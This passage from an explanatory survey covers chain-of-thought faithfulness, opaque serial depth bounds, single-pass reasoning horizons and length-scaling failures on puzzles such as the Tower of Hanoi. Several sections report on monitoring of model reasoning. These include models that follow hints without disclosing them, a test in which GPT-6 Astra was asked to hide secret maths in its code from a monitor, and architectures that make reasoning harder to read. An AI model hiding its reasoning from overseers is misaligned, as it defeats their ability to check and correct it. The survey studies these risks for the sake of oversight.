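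Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". A trace was not sufficient in the hint experiment, where a reader would come away with the wrong reason for the answer. Researchers worked out much of the mechanism for addition inside a single pass from activations alone, so a trace wasn't necessary there.

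### Computation and rationalization

The hint experiment does not show that written steps never affect the answer. A trace can be computation, when later steps and the answer depend on results written in it, or rationalization, when something else determines the answer and the text only gives reasons for it. Taking a letter from a hint requires no intermediate results, so a model can do it in one pass and then write any explanation. It cannot do the same when squaring a number a hundred times and keeping the remainder, because each squaring depends on the previous result.

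According to Baherwani and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues accept in their 2025 reply that traces may be unfaithful in simple settings, but argue that complex problems often force a model to put its reasoning into words. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued in the same year that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor without significant help when a task requires a trace. They would rather ask whether a reader can catch a problem in the trace than whether the trace is a complete account. Anthropic noted that its own questions were not hard enough to require a trace.

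Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Any text that describes a computation spread over a whole network has to leave things out, so a missing hint may show only that the trace is incomplete. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the traces flagged by the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Their argument is weaker when the missing item is the main cause of the answer, as it was for the models trained to follow wrong hints. If a model chose the wrong cause of cancer because of a hint, an explanation that leaves out the hint is misleading, however sensible the rest of it is.

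The reply applies only to the parts of a problem that a model cannot do in its activations, and the filler experiments suggest that these parts change as models improve. A single trace can also contain both computation and rationalization. A model can write out a long calculation because it needs the intermediate results, and still give a false reason for choosing that calculation.

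## How much models can do without writing steps

The first view holds only if the written steps are necessary. If a model could do the same work in one forward pass, its trace might only record a result it had already computed. Some researchers have therefore calculated how many sequential operations a network can perform between one written token and the next. Others test models on problems they must answer without writing any steps.

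### Counting operations instead of layers

The number of layers is a rough guide to the longest chain, because a layer is not one operation. It multiplies, adds up long lists of numbers and rescales vectors, and engineers can draw the line between layers in different places. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure depth with circuits instead. These resemble the Boolean circuits behind the theorems about written steps, but their wires carry ordinary numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a network is then

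Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

Here f is the function the network computes, C is any circuit that computes it, and P is any path from an input to an output. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that restriction, a circuit could store the right output for every possible input, so a very long computation would count as shallow.

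Opaque serial depth is the longest such chain with no intermediate result that people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable results are the tokens, so the chain covers the single pass that produces one token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small example, an MLP with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. A gate takes at most two inputs, so adding four products takes two rounds, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums.

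| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | Apply ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of neurons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer of neurons | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
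|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

The formula includes text length because attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions. Doubling the text adds only 8 operations to the smallest model's bound and 20 to the largest's. Nearly all the depth comes from the layers. The 27B model has 62 layers, averaging just under 190 operations each.

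### Why an upper bound is not a measure of use

Finding a network's true depth would mean searching through every circuit that computes the same function, which is probably impossible in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure the depth of the circuit that the network's design describes. A shallower circuit may exist, just as adding numbers in pairs takes fewer sequential steps than adding them from left to right. The gap between measured and true depth can be much larger for a whole network, since a network with every weight set to zero gets the same depth bound as a trained one.

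The bounds can also mislead when used to compare models. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran an automatic version of the calculation on the newer Gemma 4 models and got 21,235 for the 26B A4B model but only 13,750 for the larger 31B model. The 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had concluded that such models probably have less depth than ordinary ones, so the higher figure may come from the calculation rather than from greater depth in the model.

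Even if a model's depth were known to be several thousand gates, that would not mean it could do several thousand steps of reasoning, because one gate does very little. The month questions given to Llama3.1-8B need only two steps that a person would recognise, adding and converting the sum into a month, but the model spreads them over most of its layers and sometimes gets the second one wrong. The number of reasoning steps a model can do may therefore be much smaller than its depth.

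The result also depends on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. It passes both the current tokens and a set of vectors from one revision to the next. If people cannot read what passes between revisions, the chain runs through all 48 of them, and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they can, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's.

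Engels and colleagues tested which figure is more appropriate by cutting each vector down to the information in its few most likely tokens. With eight tokens per position, the model did as well as before on their benchmarks. When they instead kept only tokens above a probability threshold, most of these were guesses at nearby parts of the final text. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, though they warn that a similar model trained differently could be much harder to read.

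### The November 2026 redefinition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. Researchers can check whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or look at what training optimised it for. Both leave room for judgement. Heavy reinforcement learning might push traces so far from ordinary language that they no longer count as readable, and the same network's depth would then span the whole trace instead of one pass.

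Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace this judgement with rules about how a model was built. Its tokens count as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text, code or other material that people understand. The model also must not use any new tokens whose meaning did not come from that training, and its developer must not have changed it to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations. The paper calls the resulting measure NLS depth. It also loosens the definition of a gate, which may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and limits the circuit to 10²⁶ gates.

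These rules let a company calculate the depth before it trains a model. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open-weight models, the depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. However, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the depth, even if the traces turn into gibberish. The rules can also overestimate the depth, because they exclude mixtures of several tokens' vectors. DiffusionGemma passes such a mixture between revisions, so it would probably get the high figure despite the evidence that people can read most of the mixture.

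Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside tests of what models can do without writing steps. The measure gives an upper limit, and only the tests can show how close a model comes to it.

### Minutes of mathematics in a single pass

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, published a test of this kind, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*. It borrows the idea of a time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt's tasks were fairly easy competition problems, and the models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, 3.5 minutes, and Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. He had no measured human times, so he asked Opus 4.5 to estimate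 how long a typical AIME participant would need, which he described as an important caveat.

He also tested questions that chain several facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model has to recall the age, 86, before it can identify radon. Given filler tokens to help it, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of such two-step questions and about a third of three-step ones. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered about 10% of the two-step questions. On four-step questions, every model did about as well as chance.

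These results are better evidence about serial computation than the time horizon in minutes. Two or three dependent lookups is a short chain for a network that performs thousands of operations in sequence. In the mathematics test, a problem might take a person three minutes because it needs one long multiplication, or because it needs a trick that the model recognises immediately. The horizon therefore measures how hard a problem is for people, and a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean a longer chain.

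The highest published horizon is much longer, at 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, measured it and found 3.6 minutes for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute warned that the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data, which could have inflated its figure. It also had little time for the tests.

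The size of the jump is a reason to take that warning seriously. The horizon rose from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, about three doublings, between two models that came out within months of each other. At Greenblatt's rate, that increase would take more than two years. *astra is hard to monitor*, an essay published in September 2026, estimates that Astra's general progress would account for a horizon of five to nine minutes and treats the rest as unexplained. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI does not offer the public a setting in which Astra answers without reasoning.

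Other tests in the system card show both the extent and the limits of this ability. In one, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, which asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and still answered correctly, though a question like this needs only recall.

The outcome was different on mathematics problems that Astra needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. OpenAI asked it to solve them secretly during a programming task and hide the answer in its code. Astra could solve them, but a second model that read its trace and actions detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide reasoning that a task requires. However, OpenAI selected the problems because Astra needed a long trace for them, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary questions need one.

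### Better prediction and unwritten steps

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, links the ability to answer without a trace to the quality of the base model, the network as it stands after learning from text and before reinforcement learning. The measure of quality is perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

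perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing steps, and that some architectural changes also help.

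A likely reason for the link with perplexity is that people leave out steps when they write. A page may give two numbers and then their product, and a network that predicts the product well has to calculate or recall it in one pass. Better prediction could therefore come from longer chains of steps inside the network, but it could equally come from more memorised results or more heuristics that narrow the answer down, and the link does not show which.

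OpenAI has also published perplexity figures for its own models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. This fits the idea that Astra's better single-pass reasoning comes partly from better pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

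If OpenAI is right, the tasks that require written steps vary from model to model. A model may do in a single pass a calculation that its predecessor had to write out, even if both have the same number of layers. The theorems about TC⁰ still limit what a model can do in a single pass, but only for long enough inputs.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth raises the ceiling itself. A looped transformer sends the vectors from the last layer of a block back to the first layer of that block and runs it again with the same weights:

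hʳ⁺¹ = F(hʳ)

F is the block of layers and hʳ is the set of vectors at all positions after r rounds. With 60 layers and three rounds, the longest chain before the next token is 180 layers, with no added parameters. A second round also lets the lower layers use facts found too late in the first, such as the singer's name in the question about her mother. Written steps do this too, but a looped network does it without writing the name out.

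How much readable reasoning this could replace depends on the number of rounds. A fixed number of rounds multiplies the depth by that number, and the model still has to write tokens to go further. In a recurrent network that passes vectors from each position to the next, the longest chain grows with the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of a transformer at about L · (log T + log D) and that of such a recurrent network at about (L + T) · log D, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the length of the vectors. With 60 layers and a text of 100,000 tokens, T makes up nearly all of L + T, so a chain could run through the whole text without anyone being able to read it.

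Little is publicly known about Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. The article, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth and cites a person with knowledge of Astra's development. About four hours after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

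That statement gives a limit on depth but doesn't describe the design. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI accepts that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth and says this had only a minor effect on how much the trace reveals. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change that lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before each token. Neither the number of rounds nor GPT-4's number of layers is public, so "a factor of two" cannot be turned into a figure like those for Gemma.

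On a strictly sequential problem, doubling a network's depth would at most double the number of steps it can do in one pass. But on problems where a network can merge steps, each extra layer can double the number of steps it covers, as it did in Sanford and colleagues' experiments with following links. Recurrent depth could therefore account for much of Astra's jump or almost none of it, depending on how much the steps in competition problems can be merged.

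### Multiplication with the steps taken away

A model can also learn to solve problems without the written steps it once needed. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber published a training method for this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained a network to multiply by writing out the partial products and running totals. They then removed a few tokens from the start of the written steps, trained the network further until it could multiply without them, and repeated this until no steps remained. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer network from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99% accuracy. When trained directly on questions and answers, it failed on anything larger than four digits by four.

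To find out how, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues took apart a smaller network in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* in 2025. It had only two layers and multiplied four-digit numbers. With gradual removal it got every answer right, while the same network trained directly got under 1% right, and so did a 12-layer one. The difficulty lies in the middle digits of the product, each of which depends on many pairs of digits and on a carry from every earlier column. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, then

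rₖ = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ (for i + j = k) + ⌊rₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

and the k-th digit of the answer is the last digit of rₖ. For 23 × 14, r₀ is 3 × 4 = 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. Next, r₁ is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 12, giving another 2 and another carry, and r₂ is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The product is 322.

Bai and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer combine pairs of digits and leave the results in the activations at earlier positions. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed for each digit of the answer. A simple probe could read the running total rₖ from this network's activations with little error, but not from those of the directly trained one. The team then trained another network directly, with no written steps, but added a second objective of predicting rₖ, and this network reached 99%. Two layers were therefore enough, but the original direct training had failed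 to find the solution.

This result weakens the argument that a task must require written steps if models fail without them. Models can fail because they didn't learn the task in training, and written steps used only during training can fix that. But the networks still write the answer one digit at a time and read the earlier digits back, so they never do the whole multiplication in one pass. They also learned to multiply numbers of a fixed size, which isn't the same as learning a procedure that works for any length.

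This is also consistent with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which networks trained on the intermediate results of rearrangements still failed if they could not read those results back. Multiplication is in TC⁰, but composing rearrangements probably is not. Whatever the training method, a model can learn to do without written steps only if it has enough layers for the task.

### A test in a single unit

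Bounds are measured in gates and horizons in minutes of human work, so neither shows how much of its depth a model uses. A more decisive test would count dependent steps in both the network and the problem. A good candidate is repeated squaring modulo a prime, where each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after dividing by the prime. The prime would have to be large, because with 11 the series 3, 9, 4, 5 returns to 3 after four squarings, and a model could answer by counting its position in the cycle. Researchers could generate fresh problems of 2, 4, 8 or more squarings, which would rule out contamination, and find the longest series that a model completes without writing steps.

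They could then repeat this on networks that differ only in how many times they run their layers. If the longest series solved without a trace grows in proportion to the depth, and stays far below what the same network manages with a trace, the written steps are necessary beyond that length and the first view is right for problems of this kind. If the series grows much faster than the depth, the network has learned a shortcut, and a trace that lists every squaring would not show that the model needed to write them. OpenAI could run this on Astra now, which would also show whether the 30.9 minutes reflect longer chains of computation or familiar problems.

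## How accuracy changes as problems get longer

When a model writes out its steps, testing it on longer problems can show whether those steps follow an explicit procedure. A procedure's rules are the same at every length, so a model that follows one should fail on long problems only through slips, meaning occasional mistakes in single steps. A model that strings heuristics together should make slips too, but it should also fail because long problems differ from the ones it learned from. Slips alone can make accuracy fall steeply, so it helps to know how accuracy falls when they are the only cause.

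### How slips add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happens at the other steps, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of getting n steps right is then

P(n) = pⁿ

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a good example because the length of its solution is easy to control. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. To move three disks, the player moves the top two to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, and then moves the two on top of it. Each extra disk therefore slightly more than doubles the minimum number of moves, which is 2ᴺ − 1 for N disks.

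Ten disks take 1,023 moves. For an even chance of solving the puzzle, a model with per-move accuracy p needs p¹⁰²³ = 0.5, so p has to be about 0.9993, or one mistake in roughly 1,500 moves. The table shows how a model with this accuracy would do on puzzles of other sizes.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success | With a check that corrects 90% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 92% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 84% | 98% |
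| 9 | 511 | 71% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 50% | 93% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 25% | 87% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 6% | 76% |

A graph of this model's accuracy against the number of disks would show a collapse between nine and twelve disks, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

The last column assumes that the model checks each move and corrects a share k of its mistakes, which changes the formula to

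P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − k))ⁿ

If k is 90%, uncorrected mistakes become ten times rarer, so the model can make ten times as many moves with the same chance of success. In this puzzle, that allows only a little over three more disks. The benefit is smaller if the check tends to miss the kinds of mistakes the model tends to make. Reasoning models learn to check and backtrack during training, so both p and k are worth measuring for them.

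### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which a team at Apple published in June 2025. It used four puzzles called the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

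The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, which doesn't reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better, and beyond a certain size all of them scored close to zero. The reasoning models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. Near that size, they also started writing shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

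Slips on individual moves would produce some of this pattern. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to a per-move accuracy p of about 0.993. At that rate it should solve about 3% with nine disks, or less than one success in 25 attempts, and the team saw it collapse at nine.

Other results are harder to explain as random slips. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move after about 100 moves, but with twelve it did so before move 50. If every move had the same chance of error, the total length of the puzzle shouldn't affect when the first mistake comes. Over 25 attempts, the average position of the first mistake would vary by about a fifth through chance, so a drop by half suggests that the model approached the longer puzzle differently.

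The same model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, making its first mistake around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That would fit the view that the model relies on learned heuristics, but the steps in the two puzzles aren't equally hard. A player who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search for the next move, whereas River Crossing requires looking ahead.

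The most quoted finding is that accuracy collapsed at about the same problem sizes even when the team put pseudocode for the solution in the prompt. They expected an improvement because carrying out a method should be easier than finding one. But the models probably already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi, and knowing a method does not prevent mistakes in applying it. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a search procedure that tries every possible move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck, so following it faithfully takes far more steps than writing down the solution.

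### The critics and the reruns

The strongest objection in an early reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three people, yet the Apple team had counted the models' failures on these puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people is enough if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. The Apple team has since dropped the impossible cases. Accuracy still collapses without them, because the models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in a boat for two.

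Lawsen also argues that the models ran into limits on how much they could write. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the 4,095 moves needed for twelve disks but not the 8,191 needed for thirteen. The models failed well before thirteen disks, so the limit didn't stop them. The revised reply says instead that models cut their lists short, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures, but not a wrong move 100 moves into the list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main cause.

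In another test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm conclusions. The result shows that the models can state the method, which they may remember because programs for this puzzle are common, but not that they can carry it out. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose group has published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that "you want an AI system to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not one calls it reasoning.

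Some critics blamed the collapse on random sampling, because over thousands of tokens the software will sometimes pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 with the randomness switched off. It did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, and they conclude that sampling did not cause the collapse. But there is only one starting position for each number of disks, so without randomness a model gives practically the same answer every time. The rerun amounts to one attempt per size, which can't distinguish a success rate of 18% from zero. Mistakes can also happen without random sampling, because the network can give the wrong token the highest score.

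Bubeck of OpenAI, who blames a training quirk for such failures, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong. "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue," he said, adding that it would be interesting to revisit the results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2, and argues that such limits remain. It does not include GPT-5.5 or any later model, so the only support for Bubeck's claim so far is his own statement.

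A perfect score on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi wouldn't settle whether a model follows an explicit procedure or chains learned heuristics. Kambhampati expects further training to increase the number of steps a model can follow, and a lower rate of slips would do the same. The two explanations differ on what happens at the length where the model starts to fail again.

### Noise that grows with length

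The assumption that every step carries the same risk is doubtful. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing lists, addition, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. The models had reasoning switched on and made about 200 attempts at each length. They report that the formula pⁿ fits the results badly, and that accuracy stays near 100% for longer than it predicts and then drops.

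They explain the errors by the way attention works. At each step of such a task, only a few tokens matter, such as two digits and a carry. Real attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and the longer the text, the more of these there are. The resulting error in the network's vectors does no harm until it is large enough to push a wrong token ahead of the right one. This leads to a formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c:

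a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. The formula gives the chance that the combined error stays below the threshold when the error's typical size grows in proportion to c.

One of the eight tasks is a simple case of state tracking. The model starts with a number and updates it repeatedly, each time multiplying it by one given number and adding another. Starting from 2, it might multiply by 3 and add −1 to get 5, then multiply by −1 and add 8 to get 3. Every value stays between −9 and 9, so the updates don't get harder. The table shows each model's accuracy as calculated from the fitted formula, not its measured scores. The last column shows pⁿ, with p chosen to match Gemini 2.5 Pro at 200 updates.

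| Updates | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Equal risk at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 92% |
| 50 | 51% | over 99% | 99% | 84% |
| 100 | 12% | 59% | 81% | 70% |
| 200 | 2% | under 1% | 49% | 49% |

For multiplication, the team fixed one number at 7,869 and lengthened the other, so the work grew in proportion to the second number's length. All three models followed the formula here too. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the prompt told it to treat the numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. The powers of x label each digit with its place, which makes the right digit easier to find. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty lay in finding the digits, not in multiplying them.

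Without a trace, multiplication fails on much shorter numbers. GPT-2 Small's limit was four digits by four. Raju and Netrapalli ran all their tests with reasoning switched on, but on much stronger models, so the comparison shows only roughly how much a trace adds.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the two researchers relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. They also gave the models a simpler rule than Apple's pseudocode. To find which disk to move, the model writes the move number in binary and looks for the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, but it followed the same curve as in the other tasks, and the researchers attribute this to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning.

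Their formula has two adjustable numbers and describes a smooth fall, so a good fit doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause. They found that a version in which the noise grows more slowly fits about equally well. But the results show that a steep drop on long problems is compatible with a procedure that works at every length but is carried out imperfectly.

The formula failed completely in one case, the ordinary addition of two numbers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's accuracy went up and down erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it uses different methods for different lengths. When a prompt that avoided the word "addition" made the model split each number into digits and follow one fixed method, its accuracy fit the formula.

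This result matters more for the question of heuristics than any of the collapses. The strongest of the three models could follow an explicit procedure for addition when told to, but it does not seem to have used one otherwise. So whether a trace contains a procedure can depend on the prompt as well as the model.

### A million moves without a mistake

If slips are the problem, engineers can deal with them through error correction, which computers and communication networks use routinely. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length, and the final solution contained no mistakes.

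A program called the model separately for each move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the position after it. The program asked several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the votes are independent, then the accepted answer is right with probability

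pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the lead an answer needs. With p at 0.999, a model without voting would have practically no chance of getting a million moves right, since it would make about a thousand mistakes. With a lead of three votes, the whole run succeeds with a probability of about 99.9%. With p at 0.99, a lead of three gives about 34%, and a lead of four about 99%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

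Voting works only if the model doesn't make the same mistake each time. In two test runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times, as one would expect if its errors were slips, since a faulty rule would have produced the same mistakes again. In the full run, mistakes did cluster on some moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. These clusters often came with rambling answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so the program discarded very long or badly formatted answers.

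In the million-step run, ordinary software kept the position, called the model and counted the votes, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the run does not show that a model can carry out a procedure that long in its trace. It does help explain the failures in Apple's tests. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so larger puzzles don't make single moves harder when the model is given the current position. In Apple's tests the answer listed only the moves, so a model had to work out which disk was on top of a peg from a long list, much as the transformer in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof has to rebuild its tape from the record of what changed. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

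### How many tokens longer inputs need

Another way to look at length is to count the tokens a model writes. A procedure that goes through the input item by item should need a trace that grows with the input. A quick estimate shouldn't. *Reasoning about Reasoning* examines this for three tasks:

- Majority asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s.
- Triplet matching asks whether any two earlier numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number.
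- Reachability asks whether a series of one-way links leads from one point to another.

The proofs assume that, for each new token, only a fixed amount of information can pass from an earlier part of the text to the later part: a short summary that doesn't depend on how the text continues, and a few tokens that attention looks up. Suppose the summary has three bits and covers the first 20 digits of a string. The number of 1s in those digits can be anything from 0 to 20, which makes 21 possible counts, but three bits can distinguish only eight. Two different counts must therefore share a summary, and some continuation of the string gives the 1s a majority for one count but not for the other.

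A model can't tell two strings apart by looking up a few digits that are the same in both. Each written token allows a few more lookups, so the trace must grow at least in proportion to the input length. For majority, a method that keeps a running count needs about n · log n tokens for n digits, because each count takes up to about log n binary digits to write. For triplet matching, about n tokens are enough.

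The experiments used inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 problems of each size. GPT-5.2 without reasoning soon fell to the level of guessing as inputs grew. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at the largest size, but got only about 75% of the larger majority problems right. On easier tasks, such as checking whether two strings are equal, models were almost perfect without reasoning, and they didn't write more as the strings grew.

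The researchers then switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to reason in its visible answer in a set number of words. With 50 or 100 words, accuracy on triplet matching and reachability fell as the inputs grew. With 200 words, accuracy was almost perfect even at 101 items, so the model doesn't need much of what it writes without a word limit. On the majority task, the model without hidden reasoning often refused to count one digit at a time, even when told to, or jumped to a wrong total. The researchers think the model does count digit by digit in its hidden reasoning, but they could see only how many tokens that reasoning used.

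These results favour a procedure, since step-by-step processing would produce a trace that grows with the input and stops working when cut short. The proofs are weaker evidence about real models. Majority is in TC⁰, so a transformer with enough precision could solve it in a single pass, and the limit on information per token is only assumed to hold for trained networks. The growth in tokens also doesn't show what the tokens contain.

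### Telling slips from heuristics

A fall in accuracy on longer problems is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether a model follows a procedure or relies on heuristics. If a model follows a procedure and sometimes slips, its mistakes should differ from one attempt to the next, and labelling the parts or writing out the state should make them rarer. GPT-4.1 mini's moves and the polynomial trick for multiplication fit this pattern. If a model relies on heuristics, its mistakes should repeat, and its accuracy should depend on how familiar a problem looks and drop just beyond the lengths in the training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic addition and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier mistakes on longer puzzles suggest heuristics.

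A drop in accuracy on problems longer than those in training is easiest to see in small networks, because researchers control their training data. Goedecke's *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* describes an experiment at Arizona State University in which a transformer of about 600,000 parameters learned to write out chains of simple operations on letters. Its accuracy fell noticeably when a chain was even slightly longer than those in training. Goedecke objects that following a set algorithm is computation and not reasoning, because reasoning means choosing between approaches, and that little can be concluded about large networks from such a small one. Only the second objection matters here, because the question is whether a model can follow a procedure at all.

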